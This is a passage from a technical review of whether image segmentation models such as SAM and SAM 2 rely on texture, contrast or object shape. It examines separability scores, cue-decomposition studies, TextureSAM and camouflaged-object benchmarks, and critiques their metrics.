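A zebra on a lawn would score close to 1, and a toad on mud of the same colour would score much lower. The score's name is a little narrow. The first layer of such a network also responds to differences in brightness and colour, so the score covers contrast as well as texture.

The published steps do not balance the number of object and ring positions, so the score may depend partly on the object's size. If a round object looks exactly like its surroundings and has a radius of 10 grid positions, it covers about 314 positions and its ring about 393, so a classifier that always answers "ring" is right 56% of the time. If the radius is 50, the object covers about 7,854 positions and the ring about 1,649, so always answering "object" is right 83% of the time. Unless the code corrects for this, large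 compact objects score well whatever their texture, and they are probably also easier to segment.

To control how separable each object was from its background, the researchers took 484 objects from a standard set of photographs, each covering between 5% and 25% of its image. They removed each object and used an image generator to fill the gap with background. Then they put back either the original object, a version with its shape and surface strongly distorted, or a mixture of the two. Finally, they applied style transfer with a random texture at eight strengths. Stronger transfer made the object and its background look more alike.

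As the strength rose, separability and SAM's IoU fell together. The other five models behaved similarly. SAM did best on the distorted objects, slightly less well on the mixtures and worst on the originals. If SAM relied on familiar shapes, distorting a dog should have made it harder to segment. Zhang, Konz and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra contrast that distortion creates between the object and the scene. This is some of the best evidence that segmentation models depend on contrast and texture, though it doesn't isolate the effect of shape. A distorted object also meets the background in new places, where the edge may be more abrupt than that of an object photographed in its own scene.

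The researchers then tested the models on unaltered images from three datasets. MOSE is a collection of crowded and cluttered videos, from which they took about 13,000 objects. iShape has real and realistic synthetic images of antennas, branches, fences, hangers, logs and wires. Plittersdorf has footage of deer from cameras in a wildlife park, often in poor light. The researchers gave each model a tight box around the target and several points, and counted the best of its masks, so confusion about which object they wanted is unlikely to explain much of the results.

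The study measured the link between separability and IoU with two rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the objects. Kendall's tau is the share of object pairs in which the more separable object has the higher IoU, minus the share in which it has the lower IoU. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the objects' separability ranks and their IoU ranks. Across all the data, tau averaged 0.49 and rho 0.65. Without ties, a tau of 0.49 means that the more separable object had the higher IoU in about three pairs out of four. On MOSE, tau was 0.65 and rho 0.82.

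### Averaging and missing information

These correlations do not describe individual objects. To reduce noise, Zhang, Konz and colleagues gathered objects with similar IoU and similar separability into groups of five, or 20 for MOSE, and replaced each group with its average. Averaging can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose the ordinary correlation between separability and IoU is r for single objects, and we average groups of n objects that have almost the same separability. Random variation in IoU then shrinks, and the correlation between the averages becomes

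r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

If the correlation across individual objects is 0.3, the correlation across group averages is 0.58 for groups of five and 0.81 for groups of 20. The Duke researchers also matched objects on IoU, so less of the variation cancels out and averaging probably raises the correlation by less than this. Still, the rho of 0.82 on MOSE is weak evidence of how well separability predicts the mask of a single object. The evidence for the direction of the relationship is stronger, because it was the same in MOSE, among the deer and for all six kinds of object in iShape.

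A separate objection is that models may score low on objects with low separability, such as camouflaged animals, only because the images lack the information needed to segment them. The correlation between separability and score could then come from the difficulty of the images rather than a peculiarity of the model.

Zhang, Konz and colleagues reply that specialised models can handle the same objects. For iShape, they used iShapeInst, which other researchers had trained on that dataset. For the deer, they trained a Mask R-CNN, a widely used instance segmentation network. Both models had higher average IoU than the SAM family, and their accuracy depended less on separability. The table gives rho between separability and IoU.

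| Images | SAM family, average | Model trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Antennas | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Branches | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Fences | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Hangers | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Logs | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Wires | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Deer | 0.32 | −0.07 |

This answers part of the objection, because no amount of training would let a network outline the low-contrast deer if they were invisible. But a correlation remains for every kind of object in iShape, so some of the difficulty probably lies in the images.

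Training on the same dataset could explain much of the rest. A network trained on many images of deer from the same cameras can learn what a deer looks like in poor light, where deer tend to stand and perhaps what the empty clearing looks like. It can then find a faint deer by recognising it. SAM receives a box and some points but no information that the target is a deer. The comparison shows that suitable training makes these objects easier to segment, but not whether SAM fails because it relies on texture or because its training included few objects of this kind. The Mask R-CNN also wasn't trained entirely from scratch, since it started from weights trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A better control would be to fine-tune SAM on the deer images, or to ask people to outline the deer given the same box.

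### Tree-like objects

SAM also does badly on dense, branching objects, a failure that Zhang, Konz and colleagues studied and that low contrast can't explain. Its average IoU is about 0.05 on the blood vessels of the retina and about 0.2 on roads in satellite images, which branch less densely.

The researchers measure tree-likeness in two ways. The first, the contour pixel rate, is the share of an object's pixels that lie within a few pixels of its edge. At the distance they use, a square of 100 × 100 pixels scores 0.15 because most of it is interior, while a long line eight pixels wide scores 1 because every pixel is near an edge. The second measure slides windows of two sizes over the mask and compares how much the mixture of object and background varies at each size. In a tree-like object, the mixture varies a lot between small windows, which may land on a branch, a gap or an edge, but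 little between large windows, which all contain some of each.

One controlled test used single connected pieces cut from vessel and road masks, enlarged to the same size, with different random textures filling the object and background. IoU fell as the contour pixel rate rose, and the correlation was very strong, with an average rho of −0.92. On real images, the average was −0.79 without antennas and wires and −0.66 with them. The correlation was weak for antennas and wires, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of tree-likeness among those objects.

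Part of this relationship comes from how IoU is calculated. If a model draws its mask one pixel too wide on every side, the IoU is 0.96 for a square of 100 × 100 pixels but only 0.67 for a line four pixels wide. Any model with slightly imprecise edges will therefore do worse on tree-like objects. IS-Net, a network trained specifically on DIS, a dataset of finely detailed objects, fits this explanation. Its IoU fell less steeply than SAM's as tree-likeness rose, but the correlation was nearly as strong, with a rho of −0.61 compared with the SAM family's average of −0.69 on the same dataset.

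SAM's typical error on tree-like objects is to fill in the gaps, so that a net of vessels becomes one large blob. It does this less when thin branches are sparse. When the researchers thickened all the branches to nine pixels, the link between tree-likeness and IoU mostly remained, so slightly imprecise edges do not fully explain it. They suggest that SAM treats a dense net of branches as the texture of a larger, simpler object. If they are right, SAM is following texture where it should follow shape, which is closer to a shortcut than a failure in poor light is.

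One proposed explanation is that the image encoder divides the picture into square patches. When branches are thin compared with a patch, nearly every patch contains some edge and few contain only object. In the same study, SAM's attention maps, which show how strongly the encoder draws on each part of the image, were more fragmented for tree-like objects. This is weak support for the explanation, since a map that followed the branches perfectly would be fragmented too.

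The team then fine-tuned SAM on up to 1,024 images from DIS. Average IoU improved, but tree-like objects remained the hardest, even among the images used for fine-tuning. Choosing the most tree-like examples for training worked slightly worse than choosing at random. HQ-SAM, although designed to segment intricate objects, showed the same weakness to a slightly smaller degree. On the study's project page (2026), the team concludes that the limitation comes from the architecture, not the training data.

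The experiment doesn't establish that, because the researchers trained only the small mask decoder and left the large image encoder unchanged. No decoder can recover branch detail that the encoder discards, and the encoder may discard it because of its design or because of what it learned from Meta's photographs. Zhang, Konz and colleagues themselves suggest that SAM's training set contained few tree-like objects, which would point to the data. Retraining the encoder on them would help separate the two explanations. The results also extend only to SAM 2, which other researchers believe follows whole objects, and not to SAM 3.

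### New textures on familiar objects

SAM uses a difference in texture to find a border, whatever the textures are. Most earlier segmentation models had to name each object as well as outline it, so they could depend on particular textures, such as horsehair for a horse. Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Trapped in texture bias?*, tested 68 existing models, mostly for instance segmentation, for this dependence on particular textures, using 61 versions of the COCO test images.

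They used style transfer to give the images the textures of paintings. Strong style transfer can make an object's outline disappear, so they made one set of images in which only the objects changed and another in which only the background changed. Style transfer also introduces small distortions even at zero strength, so they measured accuracy at both zero and full strength to separate the effect of these distortions from that of the new texture. They scored the models by average precision, which counts an object as correct only if the model finds it, outlines it well enough and names it correctly. The table shows the share of normal performance that remained, averaged over types of model.

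| Part of the image changed | Objects scored | No new texture | Full new texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | All | 58% | 18% |
| Whole image | Large | 78% | 28% |
| Objects only | All | 72% | 47% |
| Objects only | Large | 87% | 56% |
| Background only | Large | 96% | 101% |

When the whole image changed, the models lost 42% of their performance before any new texture appeared. A study that tested only full strength would have attributed this loss to texture too. The distortions affected small objects most, with performance on them falling to 19% at zero strength. But performance on large objects with intact outlines still fell from 87% to 56% as the new texture was added, which is hard to explain unless the models depend partly on familiar texture.

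The models also used outlines. They kept far more of their performance when style transfer left the edges of objects intact, and Theodoridis and colleagues used random noise to check that the smaller altered area did not explain this. Yet no model made full use of the contrast in these images, where a painted figure stands out against an ordinary photograph. A model that followed contrast should have found such objects easily. These results support dependence on texture but count against the idea that contrast alone is enough for a model to find an object.

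Average precision doesn't distinguish between failing to outline the painted horse and failing to call it a horse. If the models failed mainly at naming, the result is further evidence of the texture bias found in classifiers and little evidence about masks. The type of pre-training made little difference, so the texture bias doesn't seem to come from ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues had argued was its source in classifiers. The design of the model mattered more. YOLACT++, SOTR and SOLOv2 were the most robust, while two designs that focus on object boundaries did no better than the standard Mask R-CNN. All these models are several years old.

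### Whether networks learn shape at all

The studies so far tested models already trained on data that contained many cues at once. Zhang and Mazurowski (2023) controlled the training data instead in *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation*. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in medical imaging, to segment polygons in synthetic pictures. In the basic version, each picture has two polygons with random textures, and the target is the one with a particular shape, so the network has to use shape to find it. In other versions they added an easier cue, either by giving the target its own set of textures or by removing the second polygon.

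They then tested each network on pictures with unfamiliar textures, with the polygons rotated or flipped, and with the picture cut into 16 squares and shuffled. For each change they calculated the relative drop in performance, d = 1 − (IoU after the change / IoU before it). Their Shape Bias Index (SBI) compares the two drops from changing shape with the drop from changing appearance:

SBI = (e^d_rotated + e^d_shuffled) / e^d_appearance

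All the networks had an IoU of at least 0.99 on pictures that contained every cue. The table gives their IoU after each change.

| What marks the target in training | New textures | Rotated or flipped | Shuffled | SBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.146 | 4.49 |
| Shape and texture | 0.288 | 0.900 | 0.641 | 1.24 |
| Shape, with no other polygon | 0.589 | 0.897 | 0.434 | 1.90 |

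(By the formula, the IoUs in the first row give an SBI of about 4.85, not the published 4.49, but the contrast with the other rows is the same.)

When shape was the only cue, the network learned it almost perfectly, and new textures barely affected its performance. When texture was also available, the network relied so little on shape that it still scored 0.90 on rotated polygons. The network trained only on images of one polygon usually marked both when given two. It had learned to segment anything that stood out from the background, as critics say SAM does. Adding the same cues to more complex, multi-part polygons had similar effects.

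Object size also mattered. Each output of a convolutional network depends on a limited area of the image. The SBI dropped suddenly once the polygons outgrew that area and no single output could depend on a whole polygon.

The conclusion that networks rarely learn shape is less secure for real images, where the data do not support it by themselves. The SBI formula has two terms in the numerator and one in the denominator, so a network that is equally sensitive to all three changes scores 2, not 1. With ordinary training, Zhang and Mazurowski report scores of 3.40 for breast scans, 2.29 for fish and 2.65 for lungs. All three are above 2, so these networks lost more from changes to shape than from changes to appearance. That may only mean that the changes to appearance were mild, and the researchers warn against comparing scores between tasks. Training can also shift the balance. Adding style-transferred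 images raised the SBI for breast scans from 3.40 to 4.10, and the IoU on scans from another manufacturer's machine rose from 0.76 to 0.82.

The study covers only U-Nets and targets of nearly constant shape. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) looked at more varied scenes and included a transformer. They made versions of two photographic datasets and a simulated one, each keeping only some of the cues, then trained a new network on each version and tested it on the original images. To keep texture without shape, for example, they divided the image into random cells and filled each with patches of a single class, such as road or vegetation. To keep shape and colour without texture, they smoothed away fine detail but preserved the strong edges.

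Neither texture nor shape was clearly more useful to learn from, and the cues ranked in almost the same order for convolutional networks and transformers. Networks trained on shape did better on small objects and near borders. These findings concern what a network can learn from a cue, not which cue it uses when several are available, so they are compatible with those of Zhang and Mazurowski.

Networks trained on shape and colour together, without texture, did surprisingly well, so segmenting street scenes and everyday photographs evidently does not require much texture. But an image smoothed in this way consists of patches of colour separated by strong edges, which count as contrast under the definitions above. A network could segment such images well by following contrast, without representing the whole object.

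## The case that segmentation models follow object structure

Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025) found in *TextureSAM* that SAM 2 does badly on images that contain only changes of texture. A model that marked a region wherever the texture changed should do well on these images. Where an annotator marks one textured surface, SAM 2 tends to return many small masks, one for each element of the pattern. They conclude that the model is biased towards shape because it learned from masks of objects, and that it overlooks borders defined only by texture. The Duke group tested the same model and found that it fails when an object's texture resembles its surroundings.

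Other support for object structure comes from researchers who remove the texture from photographs and measure how much of a model's accuracy survives.

### Splitting a texture into pieces

Cohen and colleagues used two sets of texture images. RWTD has 256 natural photographs, each divided into two regions along a border between textures. STMD consists of synthetic images made of patches of texture, with no objects. They ran SAM 2 in automatic mode, without clicks from a user, using a grid of points and quality checks like those that produced SAM's training masks.

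The team also trained a version of SAM 2, called TextureSAM, to pay more attention to texture. The training images came from ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with masks for objects and for surfaces such as walls. For each mask, the researchers picked a random close-up from a library of 5,640 textures. A neural network then represented the photograph as many soft blobs, each with a position and a set of numbers describing its appearance. Inside the mask, the researchers blended the appearance of these blobs with that of the new texture:

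new appearance = (1 − η) × original + η × texture

At η = 0 the object looks almost unchanged, and at η = 1 the new texture completely replaces its surface. (The preprint's formula swaps η and 1 − η, but 1 means full replacement in its captions.) One version of TextureSAM was trained on mild changes, with η up to 0.3, and the other on changes with η up to 1.

With SAM 2's default settings, TextureSAM returned no masks for most images. The team therefore used a grid of 64 points per side instead of 32 and lowered the minimum stability score for a mask from 0.95 to 0.2. They ran the original SAM 2 with both sets of settings. They scored each model with its masks kept separate and again after merging the pieces that belonged to the same true region. The table gives the mIoU.

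| Model | STMD, separate | STMD, merged | RWTD, separate | RWTD, merged | ADE20K, separate | ADE20K, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2, default settings | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| SAM 2, altered settings | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| TextureSAM, mild changes | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| TextureSAM, strong changes | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

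With separate masks, TextureSAM beats SAM 2 by 0.18 on STMD and about 0.2 on RWTD, even when SAM 2 uses whichever settings suit it better. The conference version of the work, *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement* (Cohen, Meivar and colleagues, 2026), reports the same two gains. It adds tests on aerial photographs, satellite images and micrographs of steel, where TextureSAM nearly doubles SAM 2's mIoU if the annotations follow texture borders.

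Merging the masks removes TextureSAM's advantage. Under the altered settings, SAM 2 scores 0.78 on STMD and TextureSAM scores 0.70, so SAM 2's many small masks mostly don't cross texture borders. This is the main evidence that SAM 2 splits textures rather than missing them.

However, the two scoring methods exaggerate in opposite directions. In the supplement to *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement*, the merging rule is to join every mask that has at least half its area inside the true region, then calculate the IoU of the result. This rule uses the true region to choose which masks to join, and it favours small masks whatever they follow. If we cut a picture into squares of 10 × 10 pixels without looking at its content, the merged squares for a square region of 100 × 100 pixels would miss the true border by 2.5 pixels on average and score an IoU of about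 0.9. A merged score of 0.78 therefore doesn't prove that SAM 2 recognised the texture border.

The score for separate masks is too harsh. In the supplement's example, a model breaks a bear into many small masks, whose average IoU is 0.0009, while the merged mask scores 0.9652. If the score averages over every mask that touches the region, as this example suggests, also finding the whole bear would barely raise it. For example, one perfect mask and 99 fragments that each cover 1% of the bear would average 0.02. SAM learned to return wholes, parts and subparts, so a low average doesn't mean that it missed the whole. The bear is also an odd illustration of a shape bias, since a model that followed object shape should have segmented it as one mask.

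Under the default settings, the low score on STMD has a different cause. Merging masks raises it only from 0.07 to 0.16, so most of each textured region had no mask to merge. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of confident masks. The border between two similar textures is probably uncertain, and masks with uncertain borders tend to fail the stability test. This part of the result suggests a preference for crisp borders more than for shape.

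TextureSAM's improvement also has more than one possible explanation. ADE20K's masks cover whole trees and walls, so training on them could teach a model to return larger regions even without new textures. The preprint doesn't compare TextureSAM with a SAM 2 trained on unaltered ADE20K images, which would separate the two effects. The stronger retexturing also reduced performance on ordinary ADE20K scenes, where the merged score fell to 0.40, compared with 0.65 for SAM 2 under the same settings.

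### Removing texture or shape

A model's failure on texture is only indirect evidence that it follows shape. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) tests shape and texture separately on 23 semantic segmentation models. Its method, cue decomposition, makes one version of each photograph with little texture and another with little shape.

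To remove texture, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour through an image in thousands of small steps. The colour flows easily along edges but hardly crosses them, so leaves or brickwork become smooth patches with sharp outlines. To remove shape, they divided the image into irregular cells (a Voronoi diagram) by assigning every pixel to the nearest of 32 random points. They then filled each cell with a piece of the same photograph taken from a random position. The true labels move with the pieces, so the model still has something to segment.

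Let Q_S be a model's mIoU on the texture-free images and Q_T its mIoU on the shuffled ones. The obvious score would be Q_S / (Q_S + Q_T), but one set of images might simply be harder than the other. Heinert and colleagues therefore divide each value by the average for all the models they tested, s for the texture-free images and t for the shuffled ones:

shape-bias score = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

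This changes the result for Mask2Former, a widely used segmentation model. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the version with a Swin-B transformer scored 0.397 on the texture-free images and 0.419 on the shuffled ones. Its raw shape share is 0.397 / (0.397 + 0.419), or 0.49, slightly in favour of texture. But the average model scored about 0.260 on the texture-free images and 0.364 on the shuffled ones. Dividing by these averages gives 1.53 for shape and 1.15 for texture, so the score becomes 1.53 / 2.68, or 0.57, in favour of shape.

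A score above 0.5 therefore means that a model does relatively better without texture than the other models in the group, not that it uses shape more than texture. If we compare Swin-B only with the eight transformers in the study, the averages become 0.393 and 0.385, and its score falls to 0.48, which changes its label from shape-biased to texture-biased even though its masks are the same.

The next table averages the published results by model type. It leaves out a few models that the researchers class as neither convolutional networks nor transformers.

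| Dataset and models | Original images | Texture removed | Shape removed | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 9 convolutional networks | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Cityscapes, 8 transformers | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| ADE20K, 7 convolutional networks | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| ADE20K, 8 transformers | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

On Cityscapes, every transformer scored above 0.5 and every convolutional network below it. Nearly all of the difference comes from the texture-free images, on which the transformers scored twice as high. This comparison doesn't depend on the normalisation and is good evidence that these transformers need texture less than the convolutional networks do.

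The ADE20K results are less consistent, with three of the eight transformers below 0.5 and two of the seven convolutional networks above it. Mask2Former with a convolutional ResNet-101 scored 0.515, slightly higher than Mask2Former with Swin-B at 0.502, although the Swin-B version was much better on the texture-free images (0.306 against 0.207). The Swin-B version was also better on the shuffled images, but the ratio doesn't show that it improved on both. Swin-B was also pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of the usual ImageNet, so the difference can't be attributed to the transformer design alone.

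The texture-free images do not isolate object structure, because diffusion leaves the contrast at strong edges intact. The shuffled images also contain more than texture, since a cell can hold a complete small object. Heinert and colleagues observe that one convolutional network still found traffic lights and signs in the shuffled images. Their score therefore compares texture and small objects with large-scale layout, outlines and contrast.

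### Near-infrared images

A high shape-bias score might still be useful if models with higher scores also produced better masks. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check this. Cars can use near-infrared cameras, which work by day and night, but few labelled images from them exist. The researchers therefore trained models on computer-generated images and tested them on real near-infrared images of car interiors and streets. The computer-generated street scenes came from the video game GTA5.

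They expected models trained on synthetic images to rely too much on texture, so they altered the training images. They used an image generator to make images look like near-infrared photographs. They also divided images into Voronoi cells and repainted some of the cells in the styles of random paintings. They calculated the same shape-bias score as Heinert and colleagues. The table gives the results for DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, on real images.

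| Training images | Interior, mIoU | Interior, shape-bias score | Street, mIoU | Street, shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real near-infrared | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Synthetic, whole image repainted | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Synthetic, near-infrared look and eight cells, each with a 25% chance of repainting | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

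On street scenes, training on the altered images with the combined method raised mIoU from 0.22 to 0.50 and closed 63.6% of the gap between synthetic and real training. Stillger and colleagues attribute such gains to a better balance between texture and shape. The results on car interiors partly fit that explanation. Training on real images of car interiors gave a much higher shape-bias score than training on synthetic ones, though the difference was smaller for the two transformer-based models in the study.

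But the score is a poor guide to mask quality. Repainting whole interior images raised it from 0.30 to 0.51 while mIoU fell slightly. On streets, the combined method more than doubled mIoU while the score fell, and the network trained on real images had the lowest score. Stillger and colleagues trace part of this to the texture half of the ratio. A network trained on the game's colour images does badly on shuffled near-infrared textures because its training data contained nothing like them, and this failure makes it look more shape-biased. Kim and colleagues object that a model can raise the cue-conflict ratio just by getting worse at texture, and the same objection applies here.

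### Learning from outlines alone

Mütze and colleagues avoid the ratio by training a new network on each cue, which also shows how much a network can learn about segmentation without texture. With all cues available, a convolutional network reached an mIoU of 0.65 on Cityscapes. A network trained on smoothed images, which keep shape and colour, reached 0.42 on the original photographs, and one trained on texture and colour reached 0.20. On the everyday photographs of PASCAL Context, the scores were 0.45, 0.31 and 0.18. In CARLA, a driving simulator that reuses a small number of distinctive textures, the gap between the cues was much smaller, at 0.61 for shape and 0.57 for texture.

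A network trained on contour maps, which show the outlines in a scene without colour or texture, scored only 0.13 on ordinary Cityscapes photographs. On contour maps of the same photographs it scored 0.56, not far below the 0.65 of a network given every cue. The low score on photographs therefore came mostly from their unfamiliar look, and outlines contain most of what a network needs to divide and label a street scene.

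This is stronger evidence for shape than the smoothed images provide, because the colours of the regions are gone. But it doesn't prove that the segmentation model worked out the objects by itself. The contour maps came from another network that had learned to keep the edges that define objects and drop the rest, so that network may already have separated many of the objects' edges from marks on their surfaces.

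Mütze and colleagues also compared accuracy near borders (within four pixels of a different class) with accuracy elsewhere. Near borders in Cityscapes, the network trained on shape and colour labelled 56% of pixels correctly, compared with 37% for the one trained on texture and colour. The training data partly explains this gap, because the texture network trained on random cells, which don't contain the true outline of a car or a person. Away from borders, the shape network was still more accurate on both photographic datasets, but in CARLA the texture network was more accurate, with 90% compared with 83%.

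Their networks all started from random weights, so pre-training could not favour either the convolutional network or the transformer. On Cityscapes, replacing the convolutional network with the transformer raised the mIoU from 0.42 to 0.50 for shape and colour, and from 0.20 to 0.32 for texture and colour. The transformer was better at learning from both shape and texture, and the improvement was larger for texture. If this holds for other designs, the advantage that Heinert and colleagues found for pre-trained transformers on texture-free images may come more from what those models learned than from how they process an image.

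### Information that does not reach the mask

A network may also contain information about shape or texture without using it in its output. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, looked for it inside image classifiers. They made pairs of images that shared either a shape or a texture, such as one photograph repainted with two textures. If a neuron's activity on the first image predicted its activity on the second across these pairs, they counted this as evidence that the neuron encoded the shared property.

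They estimate that 349 of the 2,048 dimensions in the last stage of a ResNet-50 encode shape and 692 encode texture. Training on repainted images changes these counts to 536 and 477. But the method also assigns 276 dimensions to shape in a BagNet that processes patches of only 9 × 9 pixels. Much of what the method counts as shape must therefore be local, perhaps small edges that stay in place when the texture changes.

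Their second method bears more directly on segmentation. They froze the classifier's weights and trained a few small layers to turn its internal features into a mask. One network, trained on repainted images, correctly classified a picture as a bird. But the added layers could recover only part of the bird's silhouette from the network's features, and they failed to label many of the bird's pixels "bird". Islam and colleagues conclude that a network can encode an object's shape and class without encoding which pixels belong to it. We can therefore infer little from a classifier's high shape-bias score about the masks it could support.

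Orenstein, Cohen Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Texture Evidence Live in SAM?*, applied a similar idea to the textures that SAM 2 splits. Unlike *TextureSAM*, with which it shares two authors, the study examines whether SAM 2 lacks information about these textures or has it but fails to turn it into the right masks.

The team examined SAM 2.1, an updated release of SAM 2, in two ways without changing the model. First, they took the coarsest features from its image encoder and, without any training, sorted the positions in each image into two groups with similar features. Second, they trained a small program to select and join masks produced by the frozen model. They trained this program on generated texture images, not the test photographs.

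They scored the results with mIoU and the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The ARI measures how far two segmentations of an image agree on which pairs of pixels belong together. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The table gives the ARI for RWTD, crops from ADE20K, STLD (synthetic images of a textured shape on a different texture), and pairs of textures that an image generator blended along their border.

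| Images | SAM 2.1 masks | TextureSAM masks | SAM masks, selected and joined | SAM 2.1 features, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWTD | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ADE20K crops | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| STLD | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Blended textures | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Clustering the frozen features beat SAM 2.1's own masks on every set. On RWTD, the mIoU rose even more sharply, from 0.16 to 0.86, but those two numbers don't seem to be on the same scale, so ARI gives a more cautious comparison. The best possible choice from the available masks, made using the ground truth, scored 0.86 in ARI but only 0.52 in mIoU.

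Orenstein and colleagues conclude that SAM 2 does detect texture and that its errors come from how it selects and assembles masks. Both its features and its masks support this conclusion. Choosing the single best existing mask for each RWTD photograph, again using the true answer, gave an ARI of 0.81, so in many photographs the candidates already included a mask of the whole textured region.

However, the clustering had two advantages over SAM 2's normal output. It was set to find exactly two regions, the correct number for every image, and it averaged features over large areas, which blurs away the small elements that SAM 2 would otherwise mark. Applying the same clustering to simple measurements of colour and pattern would show how much SAM 2's training contributes. The team also clustered SAM 3's features and obtained an ARI of 0.70 on RWTD. SAM 3's encoder evidently holds similar information,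 but this result doesn't show what its masks follow.

### The pebbled wall

Suppose SAM 2 is given an image of a wall covered in pebbles and returns a mask for each pebble instead of one for the wall. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a bias towards shape, since the model segments small closed shapes rather than the texture they form together. But each pebble also has a dark gap around it, so a model that followed only local contrast would return the same masks.

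The link that the Duke group found between textural separability and IoU is just as ambiguous. A model that follows contrast would miss a deer that hardly differs from the grass behind it and would find every pebble with a dark rim, but a model that follows objects could do the same, because a pebble is an object and a faint deer is hard for anyone to outline. The two groups gave SAM 2 different tasks and described its failures in opposite terms, but their measurements don't contradict each other.

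A model that grouped surfaces by texture would mark the whole wall. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with the first SAM, which usually marked a bear made of stripes as one region. The size of the elements may explain the difference, since fine stripes are harder to separate than pebbles. If so, SAM 2 should mark individual pebbles in a close photograph and the whole wall in a distant one. Both views predict that as well, because distance weakens the contrast around each pebble and makes the pebble harder to see as an object.

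To tell the two views apart, we need an image where the strongest contrast doesn't follow the pebbles' outlines. Suppose someone fills the gaps with mortar of nearly the same colour, then sprays large patches of dark paint across the wall, leaving many pebbles half painted. On a brightness scale from 0 to 100, each pebble differs from the mortar by 10, and the paint differs from the bare wall by 50. If we click on the bare half of a pebble, a model that follows objects should return the whole pebble, including the painted half. A model that follows the strongest contrast should stop at the edge of the paint, returning either half the pebble or a large bare patch of wall.

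The test needs the same wall without paint as a control. If SAM 2 can't segment the pebbles there, their outlines are too faint for it, and the painted wall can't be used as a test. The bare patch is a reasonable answer to a click, so the test should check all three of SAM 2's candidate masks and how the model ranks them. Contrast has overridden the object if the whole pebble is among the candidates on the unpainted wall but not on the painted one.

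## What photographs of camouflaged objects show

In photographs of camouflaged animals, the contrast along the animal's edge is weak without any editing. A model that needs strong contrast should do badly on them, but a low score does not prove that need, because the score also depends on the prompt. On one widely used set of such photographs, SAM 2 scores 0.17 out of 1 without a prompt and 0.89 when it receives a box around the target, although the contrast is the same in both cases.

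### The photographs and the scores

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Anabranch Network for Camouflaged Object Segmentation*, built the CAMO dataset by searching the internet for phrases such as "camouflaged animals", "hidden animals" and "camouflaged soldier". They gathered 3,000 images, removed duplicates and low-resolution pictures, and kept 1,250, which show animals, soldiers and people in body paint. Three people outlined the objects in every image, taking two to five minutes per image. The search selected pictures by how someone had described them, with no threshold for how closely an object must match its surroundings, and it left out any animal that nobody had noticed.

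COD10K is larger. According to *CAMotion* (2026), it has 5,066 images with camouflaged objects, 3,000 with only background and 1,934 with objects that are not camouflaged, but most studies use only the first group. NC4K has 4,121 images from online sources. *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) describes the usual split of these sets, where specialised networks train on 1,000 images from CAMO and 3,040 from COD10K.

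| Test set | Contents | Usual test portion |
|---|---|---|
| CHAMELEON | Animals | All 76 images |
| CAMO | Animals and people | 250 of 1,250 images |
| COD10K | Camouflaged objects with category labels | 2,026 of 5,066 images |
| NC4K | Camouflaged objects from online sources | All 4,121 images |
| MoCA-Mask | Camouflaged objects in video | 16 of 87 videos |

Studies of camouflage rarely report IoU alone. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the predicted and true values of a pixel, so lower is better. The S-measure compares the structure of the two masks, both for the object as a whole and for the four quarters around its centre. The weighted F-measure combines precision, the share of the predicted mask that lies on the object, with recall, the share of the object that the mask covers:

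F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

It also weights errors by their location. Without this weighting, and with β = 1, IoU equals F / (2 − F), so an F of 0.90 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.82.

If the animal covers 2% of the picture, an empty mask has an MAE of 0.02, which looks excellent, but an S-measure near 0.5 and an F-measure of 0. The F-measure is therefore the safest of the three scores when a model may have missed the animal entirely.

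### What a prompt changes

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models*, ran SAM and SAM 2 on the three largest photographic sets with a box prompt, a click prompt and no prompt. They drew a tight box around each connected part of the true mask. For the click prompt, a program placed up to six clicks one at a time, each deep inside an area that the current mask had got wrong. Both prompts therefore relied on the true mask. Without a prompt, the models masked everything in the picture. Zhao and colleagues then merged the masks that overlapped the true one by more than 90%, so this result also relied partly on the true mask.

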